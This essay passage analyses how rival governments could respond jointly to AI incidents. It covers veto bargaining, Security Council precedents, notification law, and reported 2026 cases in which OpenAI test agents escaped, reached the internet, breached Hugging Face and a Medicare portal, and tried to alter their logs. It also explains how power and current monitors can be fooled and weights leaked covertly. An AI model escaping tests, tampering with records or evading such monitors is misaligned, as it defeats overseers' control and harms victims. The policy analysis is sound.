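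Sung's dissertation on the same experiment, *Essays on veto bargaining games*, suggests limiting a veto player's right to make proposals, for instance by barring that member from chairing the committee. An AI body could have its technical staff draft the first proposal. The developer's government could still reject it, but would have to do so openly instead of proposing a weaker version.

A veto can also become more valuable over time. Nunnari's *Dynamic Legislative Bargaining with Veto Power* studies committees in which each decision stands until a new one replaces it. Suppose three members hold 34, 33 and 33 units, only the first has a veto, and a change needs two votes, including the first member's. The first member can offer the second one extra unit to help take 28 from the third, which leaves 61, 34 and 5. The third will then accept one more unit to help take everything from the second,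 which leaves 94, 0 and 6. One more such deal brings the first member to 99. Members who look ahead will resist these offers, but Nunnari shows that patience only slows the process. A body that regularly revises its AI thresholds could drift towards the preferences of its only veto holder in the same way. MacAskill's joint project would be exposed to this because nothing can pass without the United States. If two members had equal vetoes, each could block the other's changes.

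Talking helps in bargaining too, especially when everyone must agree. In the unanimous committees of *Communication in Bargaining Games*, discussion eliminated the losses that occurred without it and led members to divide the money equally. In majority committees, it had the opposite effect. Participants could talk without losing money in those experiments, but in *Legislative bargaining with costly communication*, every second of talk made the game more likely to end before anyone could make a proposal. Unanimity also led to longer talks than majority rule. Long discussions carry a similar risk when an agent is loose in a hospital network, because it could do more damage before the joint body agrees on a response.

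Delay is sometimes the right choice, though. *Bargaining in the Shadow of Uncertainty* (2022) builds on a theory by Hülya Eraslan and Antonio Merlo in which the amount to divide changes at random. Suppose three members can share 15 now or, after a delay, an amount worth 18 to them today, of which each expects 6. Under unanimity, nobody will accept less than 6, so the group rightly waits. Under majority rule, a proposer can immediately give one other member 6 and keep 9, which leaves the third with nothing and the group 3 worse off than if it had waited. A majority would make much the same mistake if it shut down the wrong company's model at noon when investigators expected to identify the agent's owner by evening.

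### From students to governments

These experiments are fairly convincing evidence that a veto encourages people to hold out, because the students had no political history that might explain their behaviour. They are much weaker evidence of how often governments would fail to agree, or for how long. A failed round cost an Oxford group £2 at first. Governments have far more at stake, as well as advisers and long relationships, which may make them more careful, but they also have to satisfy legislatures and allies before they can change an offer.

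Miller and Vanberg's game also differs from the earlier example, in which suspending the model left country A 2 worse off unless B paid compensation. Nobody in the game could make a loss, and each proposal specified how to divide the gain, so the students had less reason to refuse than a government that would suffer a loss.

The experimenter also paid out whatever division the group agreed on. A majority of students could therefore impose a division that a majority of governments might be unable to enforce, so the experiments make majority rule look more effective than it may be among governments. The comparison between majority rule and unanimity also doesn't apply to a body with two members, because a majority of two is both of them. For the United States and China, the findings on talking and on the cost of delay are more useful.

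### Voting rules and the output of organisations

Thomas Sommerer and colleagues compared 30 international organisations between 1980 and 2011 in *Decision-making in international organizations* (2022). They found that an organisation's policy output grew faster from year to year where members had given up more of their veto power to majority voting. Giving more authority to the organisation's own staff and letting outside groups take part also helped in some combinations.

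Organisations tend to adopt vetoes where agreement is already difficult, which complicates the comparison. Blake and Payton found unanimity much more common in security organisations, and governments negotiating over missiles would probably make fewer decisions than governments setting postal standards, whatever the voting rule. But their other main finding was that small organisations also favour unanimity, and a small group should find agreement easier. Statistical controls can account for an organisation's subject and size, but not fully for how much its members distrust each other.

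The European Community offers a better comparison, because the same governments used different rules for different subjects and extended majority voting in 1987. In *Institutional Reform and Decision-Making Efficiency in the European Union* (2000), Heiner Schulz and Thomas König found that proposals passed sooner when ministers could decide by qualified majority, a weighted form of supermajority. Ministers usually still sought consensus, but a government that knew it could be outvoted had a reason to compromise. Unlike Washington and Beijing, these governments also had a common court and a great deal of other business together.

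Counting decisions is also an imperfect test, because an organisation can adopt many trivial measures, or important ones that members then ignore. A good incident body might make only a few decisions in a year, so a low count would not prove that its veto was doing harm.

### The Security Council and the inquiry in Syria

In 2017 the UN Security Council adopted 61 resolutions, and vetoes blocked six others, five of them on Syria. That year it also tightened sanctions on North Korea four times, each time with the votes of all members, including Russia and China. On these figures, vetoes are fairly rare, and permanent members tend to use them to protect themselves or an ally.

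But the count leaves out proposals that nobody submitted because they were certain to fail. NATO members expected Russia and China to refuse, so they began bombing Yugoslavia in March 1999 without asking the Security Council to authorise it. The count therefore includes no veto for one of the Council's most serious disagreements of the decade. Governments also sometimes submit a doomed draft to make an opponent defend its position in public, which inflates the number of vetoes.

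The Council can also fail without a veto. In April 1994, two weeks into the genocide in Rwanda, it voted unanimously to cut its peacekeeping force there to 270 people. Members were unwilling to risk their own troops, and a different voting rule would not have made them send any.

The joint inquiry into chemical weapons in Syria is a clearer case of harm from the veto, because the inquiry already existed and was producing findings. The Council created it unanimously in August 2015. In 2016 the investigators blamed Syrian forces for three chlorine attacks and the Islamic State group for a mustard gas attack. Russia still agreed that November to extend the inquiry for another year. In April 2017, the nerve agent sarin killed dozens of people in the town of Khan Shaykhun.

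On 24 October Russia vetoed a further extension of the inquiry, saying the Council should see the next report first. Two days later the investigators blamed the Syrian government for the sarin attack. Russia objected that they had not visited the town and had relied on samples whose handling they could not fully trace. It vetoed an American draft on 16 November. The next day it vetoed a Japanese proposal to extend the inquiry by 30 days, which had twelve of fifteen votes, and the inquiry closed.

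Russia could end the inquiry alone because the mandate had an end date. If the inquiry had continued until the Council voted to stop it, Russia would have needed nine votes and no veto from the United States, Britain or France. Russia might not have agreed to such an inquiry in 2015, when nobody knew what the investigators would find. But governments that can agree to an open-ended inquiry at the start should prefer it to one they must renew after investigators have begun to assign blame.

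Other bodies took over some of the work. Seven months after the last veto, OPCW members voted, over Russia's opposition, to let the organisation's own staff identify attackers. The UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto, had already voted in December 2016, by 105 to 15 with 52 abstentions, to create an office to collect evidence of serious crimes in Syria for future trials. Neither the OPCW nor this office needed Syria's permission to interview refugees or analyse samples that others had brought out of the country.

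The Assembly can also take up a matter that a veto has blocked in the Council. Under the 1950 Uniting for Peace resolution, it can meet in emergency session within 24 hours and recommend collective measures, including force. The resolution's best result came in 1956, after Britain and France vetoed calls for a ceasefire in Egypt. Within a week the Assembly had created a peacekeeping force, and the first troops arrived ten days later. Egypt had agreed to receive them, and the United States was putting heavy financial pressure on Britain and France to leave.

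In 2022 no one had that kind of leverage over Russia. On 25 February it vetoed a Security Council resolution on its invasion of Ukraine. Five days later the General Assembly voted 141 to 5 to demand that it withdraw, but it did not. Since April of that year the Assembly has also met to debate every veto publicly within ten working days, though it cannot overturn one.

These workarounds produced findings, recommendations and a peacekeeping force that the host country had invited. They could not compel a great power to do anything on its own territory, and even the fastest took days. A two-member AI body would have no larger assembly to turn to unless the United States and China let another organisation take up matters they could not settle.

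### AI crises in exercises

Tabletop exercises, in which people play through an invented crisis, are closer to the subject than votes on jars or missiles. The largest published collection comes from *Intelligence Rising*, a strategy game about the development of advanced AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), by Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues, draws on 43 games played over four years. Teams play leading AI companies and governments, including those of the United States and China. They choose what to research, what to keep secret and whether to cooperate, and facilitators decide the consequences.

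International agreements emerged repeatedly in these games, and so did doubts about whether they would hold. The facilitators also saw unexpected crises change the course of play, and concluded that cooperation was crucial to avoiding catastrophe. By their account, relying on an agreement was more often the problem than reaching one, which fits the argument that a voting rule matters less than whether anyone can enforce the result. The facilitators designed and refereed the games themselves, so their observations are a useful source of ideas but weak evidence of how governments would behave.

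In the exercises described earlier, the two countries' teams in MIRI's games failed to cooperate, while RAND's participants, who all played senior American officials, disagreed among themselves. A joint body would also face internal disagreement, because each government has to settle its own position before it can consent to anything.

No published exercise appears to give rival teams the same AI incident under different decision rules. Such an exercise would not be hard to run. Several pairs of teams could handle the hospital case, with some pairs needing both sides' consent to isolate the agent and others having an engineer who can order it. The organisers could record how long each pair took and how much damage the agent did in that time. Former American and Chinese officials would be better players than students, though they too would know that no real hospital was at risk.

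### Which responses are most at risk

A veto is most likely to stop a response that would badly hurt the veto holder when the delay hurts others. For example, the United States might veto the suspension of a profitable American model that is endangering foreign hospitals. Talks will reveal these interests but not change them, so the injured country has to offer something in return for the suspension, unless the two governments agreed on how to respond before either knew whose model would fail.

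A joint inquiry is also vulnerable to a veto, particularly once it is close to naming a member or a member's ally as responsible. Other governments can often continue without the reluctant one, but more slowly and probably without the developer's logs.

The danger is much smaller when both governments would want to act if they agreed on the facts. Suppose criminals have stolen a model and are using it against banks in both countries, but Beijing thinks the traffic may be an American operation. The experiments give good reason to talk before voting in this case, since each side has evidence the other lacks and neither benefits from leaving the thieves alone. Talking should also help if they still disagree about how to share a modest burden, such as which country's data centres go offline first.

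Even then, the two sides need enough time to talk. If technicians can keep the stolen model off the banks' payment systems for a day, the two sides may well reach an agreement by exchanging evidence that they would not reach in a hurried vote. If the model is emptying accounts every minute, talking could do more harm than acting on a mistaken guess.

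## What must each side know, and how soon?

Two governments cannot discuss an escaped AI agent until at least one of them knows that it escaped and both know whose it is. In two incidents in 2026, the organisation under attack learned whose agent was responsible after nine days in one case and nearly three months in the other. No decision rule could have produced a joint response sooner, because nobody yet had a response to propose.

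### Hugging Face: nine days

OpenAI's staff had several chances to prevent the attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, a team noticed in late May that an agent was using an improvised message board and reaching the internet when it should not have been. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to a cybersecurity test, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. On 5 July responders shut down an internal server after finding that agents had taken control of it. The leaders of incident response did not understand how much the agents were communicating, and the tests resumed on 7 July. Agents reached the public internet the next day.

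Attackers broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. The company detected the intrusion and announced it on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the attack to an autonomous agent and said that the company had told law enforcement but did not know which model the agent used. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

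OpenAI and Hugging Face realised on 20 July that their investigations were connected. While investigating a new alert, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored, and contacted the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. If it already had that name on 17 July, comparing evidence then could have revealed the connection three days earlier.

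OpenAI announced its models' role in the breach of Hugging Face's systems on 21 July. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive as saying he strongly believed there had been "no malicious intent". A Chinese company attacked by an American AI agent might not have believed the same.

Fuller accounts followed on 26 August, more than six weeks after the attack. OpenAI published a 37-page report, and METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from advanced AI, published a 91-page one, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Fortune reports that OpenAI asked the outside investigators to cover only 7 to 13 July, but the web version of their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk,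 Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), gives the scope as 26 June to 13 July. Both periods exclude the warning signs of May.

A joint body could therefore have started discussing OpenAI's models on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, when OpenAI was already stopping the tests.

### The Medicare portal: 93 days

The Australian case took much longer. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from documents that a minister tabled in parliament. On 18 June (early on 19 June in Canberra), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The agent retrieved public and non-public data without anyone at Services Australia noticing, though OpenAI later found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

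OpenAI did not notice the breach either until it reviewed old agent runs after the Hugging Face attack. Its security team had recorded it by 12 August but did not email Services Australia until 10 September. The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, where staff found it about 36 hours later, on their daily check. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator heard nine days after the email arrived. Services Australia first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post that draws on reporting by the Guardian.

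News of the breach took 93 days to reach the prime minister's office. For the first 55, OpenAI had no record of it. OpenAI then knew for 29 days before telling the agency, and the news took another nine to move through the Australian government. A strict duty to notify would have shortened the 29 days, and a staffed emergency line might have shortened the nine. Neither would have affected the first 55, because detecting the breach depended on OpenAI monitoring its agents and Australia monitoring its portal. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained about OpenAI's delay, but *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that the investigation would also examine why government systems had missed the intrusion.

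The United States and Australia are close allies, and OpenAI wrote to the agency directly. A channel between governments would add a step, because the company would first have to tell the US government.

### What a useful notice contains

OpenAI said that it had wanted to finish investigating so that it could give Australian agencies a detailed account, and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Its first instinct is common, but a government that receives a warning has to decide quickly whether to disconnect something, and it can do that without the full story. It needs to know:

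- which developer and model are involved, and which addresses the agent is using;
- how the failure happened, for example whether the agent escaped from a test or somebody stole the model;
- whether the agent is still running, and what the sender is doing to stop it;
- who else may be affected;
- how sure the sender is of each point.

For the hospital, the addresses and the agent's current status matter most in the first hour. The cause can wait for a second notice.

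Senders can easily neglect the last item. Hugging Face handled it well on 16 July by stating that it did not know which model was involved and was still checking whether the attack had reached customers' data. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach) records later corrections to Hugging Face's account of the attack's length and the role of third parties. A week after its announcement, OpenAI (2026) added that the agents had also used accounts on four other services. Early notices will contain mistakes, and the recipient can allow for them if the sender separates what it has seen from what it suspects.

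OpenAI's email to Services Australia explained how the model had got in and what it had read, and offered a briefing. But it described a "security vulnerability", which may have made it look like an ordinary tip, and it went to an inbox that nobody monitored at night.

### Eight tests for escalating an incident

Somebody also has to decide which incidents deserve an international notice. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, propose eight criteria, which an assessor applies in order:

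1. Did an AI system help cause the incident?
2. Do the applicable rules exclude it, as they often exclude military uses?
3. Did the AI help someone towards a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did someone copy a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) out of the developer's control, or did the developer lose control of the system?
4. Does the incident share a cause with earlier ones, so that the assessor should judge them together?
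5. Has recognised harm occurred, and is it severe or catastrophic, the top two of five levels?
6. Does containing it require international coordination?
7. Will permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. Was it a near miss that exposed a weakness elsewhere?

If the answer to the third question is yes, international coordination should begin immediately, even if nobody has been hurt yet. The same applies if severe harm is spreading across borders. Less serious cross-border incidents and revealing near misses call for an alert, which means sharing information or offering help. Other incidents need no international response. Intent is not one of the framework's criteria, because assessors can rarely determine it at the start.

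Gomez and colleagues applied the framework to ten real incidents. Five called for coordination, including a cyber-espionage campaign in which a Chinese-linked group used Anthropic's Claude. Two led to alerts. They discarded the other three: an alleged ricin plot with no confirmed AI involvement, Israel's reported use of AI to select targets, and a school shooting whose perpetrator had earlier had violent conversations with ChatGPT. The framework excludes military systems, which is a serious gap for rival states because a stray military drone may be the incident they most need to explain to each other.

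The exercise also revealed four ways existing rules, including the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, can miss incidents. Most of their triggers require harm to have occurred, but a developer that discovers its model has been stolen may never see the damage the thief does with it. The rules also judge incidents one at a time. At its peak, the chatbot Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour, but no single image would have met a high severity threshold. Some legal tests, such as whether an incident infringes laws protecting fundamental rights, are hard to apply in an emergency. Finally, rules built around events overlook continuing harms with no clear beginning, such as chatbots worsening some users' mental health.

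For continuing harms, Gomez and colleagues suggest watching for unusual changes in how often the harm occurs, as banks do with fraud. That requires developers to agree on what to count and to keep counting it.

Ten incidents are too few to show how reliable the framework is, and the researchers made the judgements themselves. They also had to apply the severity test with some flexibility. They counted the Grok images and the psychological harm as severe after grouping related cases, although neither reached the required level in any one category of harm on the numerical scale. The exercise did not include a large set of minor incidents, so it gives little idea of how many needless alerts the framework would produce.

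OpenAI's loss of control over its agents would have met the third criterion before the agents reached Hugging Face, but only if someone had recognised it as a loss of control. Gomez and Machado stress in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that a trigger works only if the person applying it can get the necessary data. OpenAI had the data in both cases but did not understand it in time.

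### What the law already requires

As Triolo observed, a channel between governments depends on companies reporting incidents at home first. The table compares three sets of domestic rules with two older international duties. The EU entry combines the AI Act with the code of practice for developers of general-purpose models. The Chinese entry refers to the cybersecurity incident rules in force since November 2025, which are not specific to AI but are the nearest equivalent to the other two sets of domestic rules.

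| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; infringement of rights; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; serious cybersecurity breach | 2 to 15 days after the developer learns of its model's role | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| California's SB 53 | Loss of control, or theft of a model, that leads to death or injury; catastrophic harm; a model deceiving its developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | State emergency office, or a suitable authority in urgent cases |
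| China's cybersecurity incident rules | Incidents above set levels of disruption, data loss or economic damage | 1 hour for critical infrastructure, 4 hours for most other network operators | Regulators, and the police for critical infrastructure |
| Nuclear notification convention | An accident that may send significant radiation into another country | "Forthwith" | States that may be affected, directly or through the IAEA, and the IAEA itself |
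| International Health Regulations | Any case of four listed diseases; other events that meet two of four tests | 24 hours after assessment | WHO |

The European deadlines depend on the kind of harm. Developers have two days to report an irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five to report a serious cybersecurity breach. A hospital admissions system that recovers after a day might not count as irreversibly disrupted, and if the developer treated the incident as harm to patients' health instead, it would have 15 days. SB 53's threshold for catastrophic harm is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The hospital outage would fall far below that, and the developer might not have to report it unless a patient was hurt.

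The Chinese rules work quickly because they mainly bind the organisation whose network has failed, which usually notices first. If it cannot establish the cause in time, it can report the basic facts and add the rest later. Suppose an American agent disabled a large Chinese hospital. Beijing could know about the outage within hours, while Washington might not hear from the developer for two weeks, or at all. SB 53 lets California pass reports to the federal government but does not require it to. Neither SB 53 nor the EU rules require a developer to warn a victim abroad. The incident channel would therefore need to carry questions from the injured country as well as warnings from the developer's country.

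### Nuclear accidents and epidemics

The Chernobyl accident led to the nuclear convention. The reactor exploded early on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government said nothing publicly until the evening of the 28th, after detectors at a Swedish power station had picked up the fallout. Governments adopted the convention that September, and the Soviet Union, the United States and China all joined.

A state must report an accident if a significant release across a border is possible, without waiting for proof of harm. The first notice gives the time, exact location and nature of the accident. The state must then provide what it knows about the cause, the release, the weather and its protective measures, and keep this information up to date. Each member names a contact point that is always available, whereas Services Australia's inbox was not covered at all times.

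The convention leaves each state to judge whether a release is significant. Neighbours can partly check that judgement because their detectors pick up radiation. But an AI agent's traffic may pass through servers in several countries without revealing who built the agent.

The health regulations leave less to a government's judgement. A government must notify the WHO of even a single case of smallpox, SARS, wild polio or a new type of human influenza. It must also report any other event that it judges to meet at least two of four criteria: the effects are serious, the event is unusual, it may spread internationally, and it may lead to restrictions on travel or trade.

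The WHO can also act on reports from other sources and ask a government to confirm them. The government must give an initial reply within 24 hours. A similar right would let the hospital's government ask about suspicious traffic even if the developer's government had sent no warning. It would not guarantee an answer on time. The WHO asked China about the pneumonia cases in Wuhan on 1 January 2020 and received a reply on 3 January.

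Gomez and colleagues model their third criterion on the WHO's list of notifiable diseases. An AI version could include the theft of a leading model's weights and any agent running without permission in another country's critical infrastructure. But officials can argue for days about whether a developer has lost control of a system, because they have no equivalent of the laboratory test for smallpox.

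### Disputes over what counts as an incident

A body that handles only "AI incidents" must first decide whether an event is one. If this decision also requires both members to agree, either can prevent a vote on the response by disputing the label.

Something similar happened at the UN Security Council, where procedural questions are exempt from the veto. In 1945 the great powers declared that they could veto even the decision on whether a question was procedural. In May 1948 other members wanted a subcommittee to hear evidence about the Communist takeover of Czechoslovakia. The Soviet Union vetoed treating this as a procedural matter, then vetoed the subcommittee itself. When the Council considered a similar subcommittee for Laos in 1959, its president ruled that the matter was procedural, and the subcommittee went ahead despite Soviet objections. A two-member AI body would have no neutral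 president to make such a ruling.

Existing definitions of an AI incident already differ on what counts. OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026), an automated entry in its database, counts the attack as an incident because it harmed property. The attack injured nobody, so under SB 53 it would probably count only if the agents' attempts to tamper with their logs amounted to a dangerous enough deception of their developer. American and Chinese officials would also have to decide whether it was an "SI incident".

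Numerical thresholds leave less room for argument. The criteria in the EU's rules for financial companies include whether a computer failure affects more than 100,000 clients or lasts more than 24 hours. But nobody can confirm that a failure has lasted 24 hours until a day has passed. The members could avoid much of this difficulty by letting either one start an exchange of information about any event it considers an incident, and applying the stricter definition only to measures such as suspending a model.

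### The cost of too many alerts

Letting either side raise anything would produce more false alarms. OpenAI's review covered billions of agent runs. If its monitoring wrongly flagged one run in a million, every billion runs would produce 1,000 false alerts, too many to send to a foreign government. Company staff would have to filter them first, and OpenAI's staff made their 27 June mistake at that stage.

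How cautious a sender should be about issuing an alert depends on what the recipient does next. In the earlier example, country B gains 8 from a real warning by cutting itself off from A's networks. If B can check each alert first and loses, say, 0.2 by doing so, receiving alerts is worthwhile as long as more than 2.5% of them are real. If B has no time to check, it loses 12 by disconnecting over a false alert, so disconnecting is worthwhile only if more than 60% of alerts are real. Senders should therefore issue alerts on fairly weak evidence when the recipient can check them quickly. Some checks take days, however. Services Australia needed four, including a weekend, to confirm a flaw that OpenAI had described to it.

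An accurate alert can also harm the country that sends it. South Africa reported the Omicron variant of the coronavirus to the WHO on 24 November 2021, and within two days Britain, the United States and others had announced restrictions on travel from southern Africa. If a government expects its rival to respond to an AI notice by banning the developer's products, it has a similar reason to wait until it is certain before sending one. The members could promise not to impose such bans because of a notice alone, though a government under pressure at home might break that promise.

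## Can a rival's account be checked without giving up secrets?

Suppose the developer's government reports that a company's test agent escaped by accident, and that the company has deleted every copy and suspended the model. The hospital's government may doubt all three claims, but most of the evidence is on the other country's servers, which also hold the model, customers' data and details of the company's security. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes an ideal verification scheme as one that lets a country show a rival it is following agreed rules while both protect their most important secrets.

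Washington and Beijing have not published any such scheme, even for their understanding on military AI, as Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (2026), Shih, Song and other Chinese and Western researchers discuss oversight, proofs and monitoring infrastructure as complementary approaches to verification, but caution that the methods vary in maturity.

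A joint body would mainly need to check four claims.

| Claim | Main methods | Secrets at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Whose agent it was | Network forensics, preserved logs | Code, customers' data, security flaws |
| Whether it was an accident | Preserved logs, interviews | Staff identities, intelligence operations |
| Whether copies remain | Accounting for computing power, on-site inspection | Location and use of data centres |
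| Whether a suspension is holding | Power readings, network records, chip attestation | Other work on the same chips |

### Whose agent was it?

Network forensics starts from what the agent left behind at the hospital, such as network addresses, stolen passwords and files. Investigators compare these traces with the developer's records, which is how OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their inquiries in July. Security companies do this work every day, and the hospital can start its part without anyone's permission. But the traces often lead only to a rented server, and an attacker can use another company's passwords to mislead investigators.

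The developer's logs can take the inquiry further if the rival can be sure that nobody has edited them. The rival can check this with a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a file. Changing one character of the file produces a different hash, and in practice nobody can reconstruct a log from its hash. If a company deposits a hash of its logs with an outsider every hour, it commits itself to their contents without showing them. After an incident, it hands over the relevant entries, and the rival recalculates the hash to see whether it matches the one deposited.

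The company can prove that one log entry is genuine without revealing the others from that hour. It can hash the entries, combine the hashes in pairs, and repeat the pairing until a single hash, called a Merkle root, covers everything. For a log of a million entries, the proof consists of the entry and about 20 hashes.

In an incident, several companies hold pieces of the evidence, including the model's developer, the firm running the agent and the suppliers of its tools. *HANSARD* (2026), a design for investigating failures of AI agents, would have each company publish Merkle roots continuously and disclose the underlying records only under legal process. *A2A-ForensicTrace* (2026) describes a signed record of messages between agents, which shows whether entries have been inserted, deleted or reordered. Investigators can check this record offline, so a rival could check it on its own computers.

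These commitments expose later editing but not a log that was false from the start. A company can leave an event out of the log, and an agent can tamper with its own record. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) cites attempts to fake or alter transcripts in the Hugging Face incident and notes that outside commitments help only with records captured before the tampering.

The cryptography needs little computing power and is well tested, but companies have to start using it before an incident. *HANSARD* does not let investigators name a responsible party unless the organisations involved had already set up shared cryptographic commitments. Few governments would wait for evidence that good during a crisis. Still, the rule is a useful warning that an ordinary log supplied by a rival is weak evidence.

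If the hospital has recovered text that the agent wrote, investigators could also rerun the suspected model on the same inputs. With identical hardware, software and settings, a model can reproduce its earlier output exactly, as Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) explain in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. The developer could run this test in a secure facility that hides the model from the other side. A match would be strong evidence of which model wrote the text, but it would not identify who was running the model, because a stolen copy would produce the same text.

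### Was it an accident?

Logs can show that an engineer started a routine test at nine and that the agent left the test environment at ten, but investigators have to question people to find out whether an intelligence officer gave another instruction by telephone.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that interviews and whistleblower programmes can check much vaguer claims than technical methods can, such as whether a company is keeping a loosely worded safety commitment. They also need no new technology. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) count them as two of six largely independent layers of verification, alongside chip security features, taps on the data passing between chips, sensors such as power meters, and national intelligence. But Baker and colleagues are unsure how well either would work,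 because that depends on how many people know about a violation, how loyal they are and how well they lie.

A government can also choose and coach the witnesses, and an employee who contradicts the official account to a rival's investigators may go to prison. Interviews put the government's secrets at risk too, because an engineer who knows how an agent escaped probably knows how to build one. An agreed list of questions and a neutral interviewer would reduce that risk, but they would make false answers easier to prepare. Investigators will often still have to use their judgement about intent.

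### Do copies remain?

One way to look for copies is to account for computing power. A government declares its large data centres and the chips in them, and inspectors check whether the work it reports matches how those chips were used. This could reveal a secret training project, but it is much less useful for finding a surviving agent, because a finished model may run on a single server with eight chips. Baker and colleagues limit their study to activities that use thousands of chips for months. Most research on verifying AI agreements has a similar focus, so it suits a treaty on training better than a search for a runaway agent.

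Inspectors can examine a particular server if they know where it is. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) examines the nuclear agency's methods one by one as possible models for AI. Seals and cameras are among the simplest. They let inspectors tell at the next visit whether anybody has opened a container or moved material. Inspectors could seal a rack of servers in the same way.

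They could also check that a machine's memory no longer holds the model. The inspector sends enough random data to fill the memory and asks for all of it back. The machine can return the data only if it has overwritten what was there before, so the inspector never needs to see the old contents. An undeclared spare disk would defeat the test. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by the hardware firm Amodo, lists memory wipes among the techniques the firm is developing, along with a pilot that puts network taps on a rack of Nvidia chips. Amodo sells such work, so its account is better evidence that pilots exist than that they succeed.

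None of this proves that no copy of the agent exists. In practice the two governments would cancel the agent's passwords, block its known addresses and watch for its traffic over the following weeks. Both could do that without revealing secrets to each other, but they would miss a copy that stayed inactive.

### One day after a promised suspension

Suppose the developer's government announces at noon that it has suspended the model. Until then, the model fully occupied 2,000 of the 20,000 chips in a declared data centre, and the other 18,000 are still running other models. Suppose also that months ago inspectors installed every instrument they wanted, which is far more than anyone has today.

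Anyone can try the company's public service and see that the model no longer answers, and the hospital can see whether the agent's traffic has stopped. It is harder to tell whether the company is still running the model for its own use.

The power meter may not show much of a drop, because the company can give the idle chips to its other models. Nor does the total reveal how much computing took place, since the energy cost of an operation varies with the numbers involved, the format in which the chip stores them and the chip's voltage. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, work out how much hidden computation this uncertainty allows. Leaving aside uncertainty about cooling and other overheads, the limit as a share of the machine's capacity is

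*h* × (*r*₁ − *r*₀) / *r*ₛ

Here *h* is the share of capacity that the declared work uses, *r*₁ and *r*₀ are the most and least energy that one of its operations might use, and *r*ₛ is the least energy that a secret operation can use. If declared work takes up half the capacity and uses 0.8 to 1.2 units of energy per operation, and secret operations can use as little as 0.5, the company can hide work equal to 40% of capacity by running the declared work with as little energy as possible and using the energy it saves for the hidden work. The hidden work must also fit into the machine's free time.

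In the worst case measured on Nvidia A100 chips, a developer could hide secret work equal to 116% of capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because secret work may use a simpler number format that runs faster. One schedule hid at least 41% while keeping total energy use at the level of honest work. If the same held for the whole data centre, that would be four times the 10% of capacity that the suspended model used. Under the strictest conditions, in which inspectors can, among other things, rerun the declared work and observe how the chips are operating, the most that could be hidden falls to 5.9%. Inspectors could then catch the model running at its old scale, but not at half that scale.

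A promise to stop *training* a model is easier to check. During training, thousands of chips compute and then exchange results together, about once a second, and this rhythm shows up in the building's power use. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham show that a meter taking two readings a second could detect at least 96% of undisguised training runs within five minutes, with a 1% false alarm rate. The best disguise they found, varying the amount of work in each step, hid training in 73% of five-minute periods. The meter still caught 87% of these disguised runs within a day, and the disguise required 93% more computing to train an equally good model.

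Those detection rates come from simulated data centres. A battery between the chips and the meter could also smooth out the rhythm, and some ordinary work produces a similar rhythm. The method is of little use for checking a finished model that is answering questions, which is what the hospital's government fears.

A sensor on each chip would reveal more. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded the electric current of one chip doing permitted work and built a monitor to flag anything that looked different. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of training that alternated with permitted work, typically within three seconds. But an operator could completely hide one kind of covert training by adding 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm threshold. The monitor then raised no extra false alarms and still caught ordinary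 training, so a routine test would not have revealed the problem. Inspectors would therefore have to control the chip while they make the recordings. The experiments also used only one small model, and they provide no evidence that current can distinguish the suspended model from a similar one that is allowed to run.

Network records could let an inspector check a company's account without learning its secrets. Cankaya and colleagues design a device that hashes everything entering and leaving a data centre. The inspector receives only the hashes and picks some at random. The company must then supply the original data to a secure facility, which checks that the declared models produced it. If one response in a thousand came from the suspended model, checking 3,200 responses would give a 96% chance of finding a violation. The chance would fall to about 3% if the share were one in 100,000, which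 it could easily be for an agent attacking a single hospital.

The company might also smuggle the model out by hiding data in tiny variations in its other models' answers. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 200,000 fully used chips could leak a one-terabyte model this way in under three days. The data centre in this example is a tenth of that size and would need more than three weeks, so one day is probably too short to leak the model. The device is only a design, and it works only if data cannot leave the building any other way.

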